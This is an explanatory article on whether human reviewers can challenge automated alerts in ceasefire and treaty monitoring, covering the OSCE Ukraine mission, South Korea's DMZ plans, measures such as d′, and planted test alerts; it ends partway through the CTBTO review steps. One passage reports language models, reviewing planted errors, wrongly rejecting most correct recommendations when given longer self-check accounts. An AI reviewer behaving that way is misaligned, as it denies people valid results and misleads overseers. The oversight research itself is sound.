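# Can human reviewers challenge automated alerts in peace and conflict monitoring?

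## What are automated alerts in peace and conflict monitoring, and who reviews them?

Peace and conflict monitoring checks whether armed parties are keeping their agreements and whether new violence is likely. There are three main kinds. Ceasefire missions watch a front line or buffer zone and record shooting, shelling and the movement of weapons. Treaty verification bodies check whether states are keeping a standing obligation, such as the ban on nuclear test explosions. Conflict early-warning teams follow news, field reports and figures on past violence, and try to warn governments and aid organisations where people are likely to be attacked.

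An automated alert is a message from software that an event, such as shelling, a troop movement or an outbreak of violence, has happened or is likely. Peace and conflict monitoring can produce more material than staff have time to look at, so software can make the first selection. A reviewer examines the alert before anyone reports it or acts on it.

In ceasefire work, "verification" also has a narrower meaning. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) explains that monitors observe and report incidents, while a verification body can also investigate them and sometimes impose sanctions. The body that oversees the monitors decides whether an incident broke the agreement. A software alert therefore bears on whether something happened at a particular place and time. People must still decide whether it was a violation, and whose, but they do so after seeing the alert.

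### From a signal to a report

When a shell lands near a ceasefire line at night, a microphone or buried seismometer records a pulse. In a step called detection, software scans the recording and marks any stretch that stands out from the background of wind, traffic and farm machinery. It then scores the stretch by how closely it resembles known explosions, and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that somebody chose earlier. A pulse that scores lower stays in the archive, where probably nobody will ever look at it.

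The alert appears on a screen in an operations room, where a reviewer compares it with other available evidence, such as a camera that faces the same way or a patrol's notes. The reviewer then accepts or overrides the alert. Overriding means rejecting or changing what the software reported. Accepted alerts go into a report for people who can respond, such as a joint commission of officers from both sides, a foreign ministry or a commander. Text monitoring follows the same stages, but the "sensor" is a stream of news items or social media posts, and the score measures how closely a post resembles earlier accounts of an attack.

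Detection alerts are for events that have already happened, such as shelling, so a reviewer can in principle check them against craters, recordings and witness accounts. Forecast alerts are for violence that the software predicts is likely next week or next month, so a reviewer has no event to check when the alert is issued.

Software can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alert, for an event that did not happen or did not happen as described, or it can leave a missed event, a real one for which it raised no alert. The threshold trades one error against the other. How many alerts turn out to be right also depends on the base rate, the share of all recorded signals that come from real events of the kind sought. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real events that set off an alert and *f* the share of all other signals that set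 one off by mistake, then

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A hypothetical example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose the sensors along a front record 10,000 signals a night, and the software catches 95% of real explosions and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. During heavy fighting, when 1,000 of the signals are explosions, the software raises 950 correct alerts and 450 false ones, a precision of 68%. When a ceasefire begins to hold and only 100 of the signals are explosions, the same software raises 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, and precision drops to 16%. The mission could raise the threshold until the software flags only 1% of harmless signals, but if it then caught only 80% of explosions, precision would rise to 45% while missed explosions increased from 5 to 20. A single alert is therefore weaker evidence when the front is quieter, which is also when a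 wrong accusation can do the most damage to the peace.

A score of this kind measures resemblance, not seriousness. Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* (2025), warn that missions using technical means are tempted to follow every shot, although the number of shots is a poor measure of how serious a violation is. A reviewer may have to judge both whether the alert is true and whether it matters.

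### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The fullest public account of such work in a ceasefire covers the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states, deployed the mission in March 2014. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) describes it as the world's largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring operation. It oversaw the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine until the Russian invasion of early 2022. Its monitors were unarmed civilians with a mandate to establish and report facts, but not to say which side had broken the ceasefire.

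At first, OSCE monitors counted explosions and bursts of fire by ear and eye, following an internal method, according to *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's study of the mission's first five years. On one day in August 2016, a patrol in the town of Avdiivka logged 25 explosions of undetermined type, with their distances and compass directions. Patrols did not go out at night, and after a mine killed a patrol member in 2017, they kept to hard-surfaced roads. Equipment partly filled these gaps. By the spring of 2021, the mission had about 50 drones, 27 fixed cameras and a trial of acoustic sensors, Andreas Wittkowsky reported in The Global Observatory's *Human or Machine?*. Technical systems recorded most of the ceasefire violations, mainly at night.

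Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020) report in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* that the mission detected over 50,000 ceasefire violations in the third quarter of 2019. About 60% of all violations occurred at night. Of the weapons the mission found that quarter in places where the agreements forbade them, long-range drones detected 44%, patrols 34%, small drones 14%, and satellite or aerial images 7%. These percentages don't account for weapons that every method missed.

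The table shows who looked at the material, based on Giardullo and colleagues and *A view from above*, an OSCE feature on a drone patrol.

| Source | What it supplied | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle patrols | Explosions and gunfire that monitors heard or saw | The monitors themselves, then staff in Kyiv |
| Fixed cameras | Daylight and thermal video of hotspots, crossing points and disengagement areas, live to Kyiv | Operators at the Technical Monitoring Centre |
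| Long-range drones | Video of remote areas, with infrared for night flights | A contractor's camera operator, usually with a monitor alongside, then mission staff |
| Short- and mid-range drones | Photographs and video of weapons, mines and damage | Monitors at the patrol hub, then imagery analysts in Kyiv |
| Acoustic sensors, on trial | Sound, live to Kyiv | The Technical Monitoring Centre |
| Satellites | Images of military equipment, training areas and battle damage | Outside agencies, among them the EU Satellite Centre, and the mission's own analysts |

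Machines recorded and transmitted the footage, and people did most of the work after that. In 2018 the mission set up the Technical Monitoring Centre in Kyiv to receive live feeds around the clock. Operators there cut clips of ceasefire violations from the video, sometimes hundreds in a day. Giardullo and colleagues describe no software that found the violations for them. The Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine* likewise describes the ground cameras as passively documenting what happened in front of them. The mission did use software to combine drone photographs into three-dimensional models of damaged villages, and it was building a mapping system to bring its data together, but such programs organise evidence and do not raise alerts.

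The published accounts leave open whether automatic detection, AI or otherwise, played a part in the mission's acoustic sensors, satellite work or night-time camera monitoring. A former deputy head of the mission said the acoustic sensors could detect violations, give the direction of fire and sometimes pinpoint its origin, which suggests some automatic processing. However, Giardullo and colleagues found no clear success with the sensors, and too little public information for a proper evaluation. The EU Satellite Centre delivered 510 products in 2017, some of them for "change detection", a comparison of images from different dates that an analyst can do by eye or with software. Nobody has published whether the camera operators in Kyiv had motion-detection tools to help them at night. On present evidence, it would be wrong to cite the mission as a case of people reviewing AI alerts, since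 its staff mostly did the detecting themselves.

They were also very busy. The OSCE recorded 401,336 violations in 2017, about 1,100 a day, and up to 60 patrol reports came in daily on top of the images. Monitors often waited so long for satellite and drone images that they could not use them to plan patrols. *Analysis for Peace*, a study of software and methods in UN and OSCE missions, found that both organisations had put their effort into collecting information and still lacked strong systems for analysing it.

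The mission's reporting unit in Kyiv then drafted the daily report from what the monitoring teams and technical units sent in. The OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna and the state chairing the organisation checked the draft for clarity and errors, and the chairmanship cleared it for release, all under constant time pressure. Four or five people might have handled a single entry. But editing the draft did not involve going back to the footage, so even a careful edit could easily miss a flash that an operator had misread.

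### Where automation is heading

In 2022 automatic analysis was still rare in ceasefire work. In *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (2022), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Grand-Clément sorted 18 technologies by whether they collect, analyse or communicate data. She found that missions used technology mainly to collect data and made limited use of analytical tools, a category that included artificial intelligence. She also found that technology suited monitoring better than verification. Simple alerts had existed for some time. The UN force in Cyprus has used cameras with motion sensors to watch its buffer zone, according to ZIF, the Berlin Center for International Peace Operations. These sensors can register movement, but a person has to identify what moved.

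The pressure to automate comes largely from the distances to be monitored. A future ceasefire line between Russia and Ukraine could run for more than 1,000 km, with a buffer zone 15 km wide. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes monitoring it with layers of satellites, drones, radar, cameras and ground sensors. Some of these would produce alerts that only report that something has been detected. For example, an intrusion detection system around a store of withdrawn weapons would register any movement in or out. Dando et al. (2025) propose using methods from nuclear-test monitoring to detect explosions from vibrations in the ground and air, which could give basic coverage even where there are no cameras.

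Kemp wants people to operate the equipment, analyse the data and write the reports. He also warns against ranking what machines record above what civilian monitors record, because the parties may then dismiss any violation that no sensor documented. The same ranking would make it harder for a reviewer to challenge an alert, since the best reason to doubt one is very often something that a patrol saw or heard from a villager.

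South Korea has gone furthest in its plans. The demilitarised zone between the two Koreas is 240 km long and 4 km wide, and holds an estimated two million mines and unexploded munitions. Soldiers watch it with the support of thousands of cameras, but the population is shrinking and the army with it. Bosack (2026), in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*, sets out the government's answer, a plan in three phases:

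- Drones, ground robots and remotely controlled weapon stations join the soldiers already in the zone.
- Fewer soldiers stay in the zone, and operators at a hub in the rear control the machines and oversee AI-based surveillance and reporting.
- The systems run autonomously, and people step in only to deal with incidents or problems.

In the first phase, which has begun, the military has brought in remotely controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns and started running AI recognition software on the cameras. Bosack, a former deputy secretary of the UN Command's armistice commission in Korea, says that in this type of system, software can scan the footage for people, vehicles or unusual activity and prompt a report to an operations centre, where people decide how to respond. He gives no threshold or error rate for the Korean software and does not say who currently checks what it flags.

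Reviewers have a much smaller role in some phases than in others. An operator at the rear hub can still question an alert, but has little evidence beyond the footage that triggered it. Under full autonomy, no one routinely reviews alerts, and a person arrives only when something has visibly gone wrong or the system has classed it as an incident. The reviewers would also be soldiers from one of the two hostile sides, whereas the staff in Kyiv worked for a third party.

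Bosack notes that North Korean soldiers sometimes do manual labour in the zone, and that their axes and other tools can look like small arms on camera, especially on thermal images. People also occasionally defect across the line. The software could therefore correctly detect men in the zone but misjudge what they are carrying or why they came. Bosack recommends keeping a person in the decision loop of any system that can use force, but says autonomous operation may be acceptable for unarmed fixed surveillance. This safeguards the decision to fire more than the accuracy of the alert. The officer making that decision may be working from a report that already contains the words "armed men", and unless somebody has questioned them beforehand, the decision rests on the machine's description. Bosack also calls more generally for balancing automation with human judgement and for training before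 deployment, but he finds that political haste in Seoul is cutting both training and field tests short.

Drones complicate matters further because both monitors and armies fly them. If an agreement does not settle which drones may fly where, a reviewer can confirm that an alert about a drone is accurate and still be unable to tell whether it concerns a violation. The Korean armistice of 1953, for example, has no provision for uncrewed systems, and Seoul has not discussed its monitoring drones with the North. UNIDIR's *Integrating uncrewed aerial systems into ceasefire agreements* (2026) offers mediators, negotiators and monitoring mechanisms practical options for addressing the risks of drones in such agreements.

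### What a wrong report can cause

The most direct harm is a false accusation. The OSCE mission took care not to assign blame, but governments in the organisation's Permanent Council quoted its reports to do so. They could have used an incorrect entry about the direction of fire in the same way.

Retaliation can follow quickly. Bosack cites two recent cases from the border between Thailand and Cambodia, neither of which, in his account, involved an automated alert. In November 2025, after a mine exploded in the border area, Thailand suspended its obligations under a peace accord on the same day that it claimed a Cambodian violation. In January 2026, ten days into a new ceasefire, an explosion injured a Thai soldier. Cambodia attributed it to the negligent discharge of a weapon, while the Thai foreign ministry issued a statement about Cambodian forces firing into the area. An acoustic sensor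 would have registered the same sound in either case. Even an alert that was accurate about the explosion could have helped to start a fight if the report sent up the chain described it as an attack.

A reviewer who sees only the alerts can reject a false one but cannot find an event that the software missed. On 4 September 2014, the OSCE mission issued an urgent report on shelling and heavy fighting around the city of Mariupol, where residents feared an attack. If the mission had depended on software that scored signs of the fighting below its alert threshold, there would have been no alert for a reviewer to examine and no warning for the people in the city. To find missed events, somebody has to go through recordings that the software did not flag, or talk to local residents, as the patrols in Ukraine did.

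## What separates a real review from a nominal one, and how can it be measured?

Suppose sensors along a ceasefire line raise an alert for an explosion, a reviewer accepts it, and a patrol later finds the crater. The alert was correct, but it would have gone into the report even if nobody had reviewed it. So you can't learn much from correct alerts about whether a review works. A better test is whether the reviewer would have changed the alert if it had been wrong.

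A nominal review exists formally but would rarely change a wrong alert. In an effective review, the reviewer changes wrong alerts much more often than right ones. Right alerts must be included in the comparison because a reviewer who rejected everything would always pass the counterfactual test of whether a wrong alert would be changed, but would leave the mission with nothing to report.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish report that "nominal human control" has become a topic in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Human control is nominal in this sense when an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame, and those people lack the time, understanding or ability to influence what the system does.

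### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most detailed account of what such a person is missing. They argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a reviewer, this means that a rejected alert stays out of the report.
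- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. A reviewer needs evidence other than the alert itself, and some idea of what the software tends to get wrong.
- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who has watched an empty field on a thermal camera for seven hours may no longer be able to.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

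The first condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's decisions by default. A real option can also become a pseudo-option, as in Poland's employment offices. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

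Fitting intentions are particularly hard to ensure in conflict monitoring. A soldier reviewing alerts under the South Korean plan for the demilitarised zone could have excellent evidence and full authority, and use both to reject accurate alerts about his own army. Even in a third-party mission, a monitor's home government may favour one side.

Other writers consider the whole system, not just the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the debate on autonomous weapons and argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person could be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the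 relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

The tracking condition resembles the counterfactual test, applied to the machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. Suppose the parties to a ceasefire agree to allow controlled demolition of old mines on weekday mornings. An alert system that tracks the mission's purposes would stop presenting those blasts as suspected attacks. If nobody can change the software, reviewers must reject the same kind of alert every morning, and even a competent reviewer may be working in a poorly controlled system. The tracing condition applies to the engineer who set the threshold and the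 official who approved it, as well as the reviewer whose name is on the report.

The EDPS defines oversight as "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and as "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. It also restates the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but replaces self-control, which concerns the person's state of mind, with agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. The EDPS is mainly concerned with employers who discourage overrides, and it says that the operator is not solely responsible for meeting the conditions. Both versions are useful for monitoring, because either exhaustion or fear can lead a reviewer to let a false alert through.

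Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by its results, namely whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, people find the system's mistakes and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people also leave correct outputs alone, reliably enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Alert review needs at least error detection, and a mission that wants a complete record also needs reviewers who do not reject true alerts.

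Of these accounts, the one by Sterz and colleagues is the most useful for finding out why a review fails. It can't be used to establish whether a review works, because it requires a reviewer to have "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is. The outcome-based definitions have a different problem, which is that a ceasefire can hold or collapse however careful the review was. A mission therefore can't judge its reviewers by whether fighting resumes, but it can count how many wrong alerts they change.

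Counting the errors that reviewers catch takes more work than inspecting the arrangements for review. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare the two approaches for laws such as the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. This is cheap, but the auditor risks assuming that the oversight works. An empirical test, in which people monitor a system and researchers record which errors they catch, provides evidence of whether it does. However, such a test takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. For alert review, a checklist can quickly expose a nominal review, such as one where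 the reviewer cannot open the recording, but passing the checklist is weak evidence that a review is effective.

### Four powers of a reviewer

The table lists four forms that a reviewer's causal power can take, with a way to test each. A reviewer may have some of them without the others. Most of the tests use material that the mission has planted and whose true answer it knows.

| Power | What the reviewer does | A way to test it |
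|---|---|---|
| Question | Holds the alert open and asks for more evidence, such as the full recording or a patrol's notes | Record how often reviewers ask, and whether the evidence arrives before the report is due |
| Correct | Changes a detail, such as the weapon, the time or the direction of fire | Plant an alert for a real explosion with the wrong direction |
| Refuse | Keeps the alert out of the report | Plant an alert for an event that never happened |
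| Add | Enters an event for which the software raised no alert | Insert a recording of a real explosion without an alert |

The power to question is of little use without one of the other powers. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

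Many alerts are partly right, so being able to correct an alert matters as much as being able to reject it. An alert might report "armed men" in the Korean demilitarised zone when the men are labourers carrying axes. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", the reviewer must either report an armed incursion or delete a real crossing of the line. A text box for corrections solves this only if the corrected wording replaces the original everywhere it appears, including on the commander's map.

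The power to add is the easiest to forget, because no alert prompts anyone to use it.

### Telling alerts apart and being willing to reject them

For alerts that a reviewer sees, let *H* be the chance that the reviewer rejects a false alert, and *F* the chance that the reviewer rejects a true one. *H* is the counterfactual test expressed as a number. *H* is much higher than *F* in an effective review and close to zero in a nominal one. Correcting an alert can count as rejecting the part that was wrong.

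*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. In the theory's simplest version, each alert leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt. False alerts raise more doubt on average, but a real explosion behind a hill can look doubtful and a tractor backfiring can sound convincing. The levels of doubt from true and false alerts therefore overlap, and they form two bell curves of the same width. The reviewer rejects every alert that raises more doubt than their personal cut-off.

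Two measures follow from this picture:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The standard bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a proportion *p*, *z*(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under this curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so *z*(0.5) = 0, while *z*(0.9) is about 1.28 and *z*(0.025) is about −1.96.

The first measure is discrimination, or *d′* (pronounced "d prime"). It is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. The second is reluctance to reject, or *c*, which is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the reviewer needs a lot of doubt before rejecting an alert and negative when a little is enough.

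Now take three hypothetical reviewers who each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are false.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts rejected, of 20 | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| True alerts rejected, of 80 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Share of all alerts overridden | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 3.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Reluctance, *c* | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| False alerts among those accepted | 2 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 10 of 90 |

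For A, *H* is 18/20 = 0.9 and *F* is 2/80 = 0.025, so *d′* = 1.28 + 1.96 = 3.24. For B, both rates are 0.2, so *d′* is 0. Both override 20 alerts, but A removes nearly all the false ones, while B does no better than picking 20 at random. After B's review, one in five of the accepted alerts is still false, and the mission has lost 16 real events.

Override and agreement rates can't show on their own whether a review is real. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system were right 95% of the time, officers who judged every case correctly would follow it just as often. The figure is a good reason to investigate, but an investigator would need to know which recommendations the officers changed.

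C is fairly good at telling true alerts from false ones but rarely overrides any. Because C rejected no true alerts, *F* would be 0 and *z*(*F*) infinite, so the table uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. An analyst comparing reviewers would correct all of their figures, which lowers A's *d′* to about 3.0. C might be a junior monitor who has to justify every override in writing. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may stop overriding it when they cannot easily explain their doubts. Interface design can also matter, and Benk and Miller (2026) use signal detection theory to examine how it changes the threshold at which people accept evidence.

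B and C need different remedies. B needs better evidence or more training, and letting B override more often would only produce more random rejections. C needs backing from a superior, or a shorter form. A mission that knew only that both let through many false alerts could easily choose the wrong remedies, by training C and giving B more authority.

The two rates also determine how much a review improves the record. Review multiplies the odds that an accepted alert is true by (1 − *F*)/(1 − *H*), which is 9.75 for A and 1 for B. When the front is quiet, even an excellent reviewer cannot fully make up for software that flags too much. On the quiet night described earlier, the software raised 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, a precision of 16%. If A kept up the same rates, about 93 true alerts and 50 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 65%, but about a third of the explosions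 in the report would still be false.

A high *H* can mislead if nobody measures *F*. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by having five language models review restaurant recommendations. Some contained a planted error, and the models always had the evidence needed to find it. Each recommendation came with an account of its own checking, which the researchers made more or less detailed. Together, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Counting only the errors caught would have missed this change. The two most advanced models barely changed, and the experiment does not establish how people would behave, but *H* does not measure wrongful rejections for any reviewer, human or AI.

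*d′* may change when a reviewer merely becomes more or less willing to reject alerts, although it is supposed to stay the same. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested this with 31 professional airport screeners. They were told to decide as usual in one condition and to call for a bag search more readily in another. *d′* fell in the second condition, although the screeners' ability had presumably not changed. The likely reason is that the two bell curves have different widths, perhaps because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others.

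To correct for this, Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a second measure:

*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* *z*(*F*)]

Here *s* is the ratio of the two widths, which they suggest setting at 0.5 for baggage screening. False alerts in conflict monitoring probably vary in difficulty too, but the right value of *s* could differ. With *s* at 0.6, if reviewer A became more suspicious and *F* rose from 2.5% to 20%, *d′* would drop from 3.2 to 2.8 without any loss of skill. A mission should therefore publish *H* and *F* themselves and treat small differences in *d′* with caution. It should also calculate both rates separately for alerts that implicate each side, because a partisan reviewer's average rates can look acceptable.

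### Estimating the rates

Estimating *H* and *F* requires knowing which alerts were false. There are several ways to find out, and each misses something different.

Planted false alerts are the most direct test of a review, because the mission knows the right answer in advance. The best precedent comes from airports, where real bombs and guns are so rare that screeners could work for years without seeing one. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that many countries require the technique. Screeners at the airport they studied caught 88% of the projected items. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose performance falls below a minimum must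 take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

The precedent is inexact because a screener has to find a projected gun, which is much like finding an event that the software missed, whereas a reviewer has to reject a planted false alert. Airports also use the technique to calculate only the share of items caught. A screener who sent every bag for a search would score 100%, so a mission that copied the method would need to estimate *F* separately.

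Chen and colleagues checked whether a model that rejected a faulty recommendation also named the requirement that the recommendation violated, and it did in 98% of catches. This check would transfer well to a ceasefire mission, which could ask reviewers for a short reason with each rejection. A reviewer who rejects a planted alert because "the camera was offline" when the camera was working has caught the error by luck.

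In a blind second review, another person examines the same evidence without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person confirms or challenges a decision already made, from a parallel one, in which two people judge independently. Only the parallel form is a fair test, because an earlier decision can influence the second person. To make the review fully blind, the mission should also hide the software's score and mix in recordings that the software did not flag, so that the second reviewer can't tell which ones it flagged.

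Agreement between two reviewers doesn't prove that their judgments are sound. If each independently accepted 80% of alerts at random, they would agree 68% of the time. They may also make the same mistake because they are looking at the same blurred image. Disagreements are more informative because a third person can investigate them with better evidence.

Evidence later collected on the ground is the strongest, when it exists. A patrol may find a crater at the site, or a farmer may explain that he was blasting a tree stump. But missions tend to get this evidence for places they can reach, and they have little reason to follow up an alert that a reviewer has already rejected. A true alert rejected by mistake may therefore never be discovered, and *F* will look too low.

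Investigators can estimate both rates by checking random samples of accepted and rejected alerts and scaling each result up to the size of its group. Suppose reviewers accept 800 of 1,000 alerts and reject 200. Investigators check 50 from each group and find that 5 of the accepted alerts were false and 10 of the rejected ones were true. Scaled up, that makes 80 false alerts accepted and 40 true ones rejected. *H*, the share of false alerts that reviewers rejected, is then 160/240, or 67%. *F*, the share of true alerts they rejected, is 40/760, or 5%. An analyst who pooled the 100 checked alerts without scaling would overestimate both rates, at 89% and 18%.

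Time logs are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can show that a review was nominal but not that it was effective. A reviewer who accepts an alert after six seconds can't have watched all of a forty-second video at normal speed, but one who took ten minutes may have studied every frame or been away from the screen. Logs are more useful if they also record which files the reviewer opened.

Missed events need a separate estimate, because *H* and *F* cover only the alerts that the software raised. Random checks of unflagged recordings are very inefficient. On the quiet night in the earlier example, the software missed 5 explosions among the 9,410 signals it did not flag. Someone who checked 500 of those signals at random would find, on average, about a quarter of one explosion. It would be better to focus on signals that scored just below the threshold, compare the archive with reports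 from patrols and residents, and insert recordings of past explosions without an alert.

### How certain the results are

If a team rejects 24 of 30 planted false alerts, the estimate of *H* is 80%, but a slightly easier or harder set of 30 could have given a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95% range of roughly 63% to 90%. Even if *F* were known to be exactly 2.5%, *d′* could plausibly lie between 2.3 and 3.3.

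This is precise enough to identify a nominal review. A team that rejected only 3 of the 30 would have a range of about 3% to 26%, far below the first team's. But 30 alerts are too few to rank two competent teams, or to tell whether a new screen layout raised *H* from 75% to 80%. With 96 of 120 rejected, the range is 72% to 86%, so using four times as many alerts makes the range roughly half as wide.

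The calculation also assumes that each planted alert is a separate test. If all 30 are copies of the same recording of a backfiring tractor, a reviewer who recognises the sound will catch every one but may still accept a false alert caused by thunder. And if six people reviewed five alerts each, the team could catch 80% even if one member accepted everything.

### Objections to planted alerts

Riz à Porta and colleagues offer good evidence for the objection that planted material looks fake. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport, and 34% of the images had visible flaws in how the item was placed or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If reviewers learn to spot the plants, their scores will rise while their ability to catch real errors stays the same. The researchers still conclude that the technique serves its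 purpose, and their results suggest how to improve it. Only 8% of the images with a weapon projected into a bag or other luggage had such problems, compared with 65% of those with a weapon projected onto loose items in a tray.

A monitoring mission could avoid many of these flaws by planting its own past false alerts, with the original sensor noise and camera footage. It would have to change the dates and choose nights with similar weather, or a reviewer might notice a mismatch, such as snow in footage dated July. But past false alerts only test whether reviewers catch kinds of error that somebody has already recognised. Sterchi and colleagues used prohibited items that screeners knew from training for the easier half of their task, and unfamiliar items for the harder half. A mission should likewise include both familiar and unfamiliar errors, and replace its planted alerts after each software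 update, since the new version may fail in new ways.

Planting can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less inclined to report one, and airports use projected threats partly to counteract this. Reviewers who know that some alerts are fake may also become more suspicious. That may help while the programme lasts, but it would make the measured *H* too high for a mission that stops planting. *F* could rise as well, so the mission should compare it before and after the programme begins.

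How much planted alerts add to reviewers' workload depends mostly on how many real alerts there are. At three minutes each, 30 planted alerts take an hour and a half to review. On a front with 590 alerts a night, one planted alert a night adds less than 0.2% to the workload. A small mission with ten alerts a week would have to make almost one in five of its alerts fake to plant 30 in three months. It would do better to have a second person review every real alert blind, which would take half an hour a week at that volume.

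The most serious objection to planted alerts is the danger to the live record. At an airport, nobody is harmed when a screener misses a gun image projected onto an X-ray. In a ceasefire mission, a planted alert that a reviewer accepts could enter the daily report as a violation, and a government could quote it as an accusation. If the mistake became public, either side could dismiss the entire record as fabricated. A reviewer might also send a patrol down a mined road to investigate an explosion that never happened.

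Some safeguards can reduce these risks. Each planted alert can carry a hidden label that stops the software from exporting it, and the software can tell reviewers that the alert was planted as soon as they make a decision or ask for outside help. A supervisor who is not reviewing that night should hold the list of planted alerts and be able to cancel the exercise if fighting breaks out. But if the test ends before reviewers can telephone a patrol, it measures only what they can do from their desks. And a label that fails once in 1,000 times is probably not reliable enough for an organisation whose influence depends on both sides believing its reports.

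For public ceasefire reporting, keeping planted alerts out of the live system would usually be safer. The mission can copy a past night's recordings to a separate system, add false alerts and unflagged explosions, and have reviewers work through a full shift at the normal pace. They will know it is an exercise and will probably try harder than usual, so the resulting *H* is best read as an upper limit. Blind second reviews of a random sample of real alerts can then show how far ordinary work falls below that limit.

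## Where do reviewers routinely overrule the machine?

Analysts at the International Data Centre in Vienna overrule software every day and have published figures on how often. The centre belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is setting up the system to verify a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions but has not yet entered into force. Stations around the world send the centre recordings of vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and infrasound (very low-pitched sound) in the air. Software searches the recordings for events, most of which are earthquakes, and analysts decide which are real.

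### How an automatic list becomes a reviewed bulletin

The software first marks each wave that reaches a station and labels its type. An earthquake or explosion sends out several types of wave, which take different routes through the Earth at different speeds, so a wrong label can put the source at the wrong distance. In the next step, association, the software groups waves from different stations that a single event could have caused, and calculates the event's time, place and magnitude. If it groups together waves from small earthquakes in distant parts of the world, it records an event that never happened.

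Qorbani, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, describe the three Standard Event Lists that the software issues. SEL1 appears one hour behind real time. SEL2 follows after four hours and adds infrasound and data from extra seismic stations. SEL3 follows after six hours and adds data that arrived late. The analysts then work from SEL3:

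1. In the first pass, they open each event, reject it if it is bogus, and otherwise correct its wave labels, arrival times and location.
2. They scan for events that the software missed, using suggestions from other programs and looking through the recordings themselves.
3. In a review, they check the location and the supporting waves of every event they have kept.
4. In a final quality check, they look for inconsistencies across the whole bulletin.

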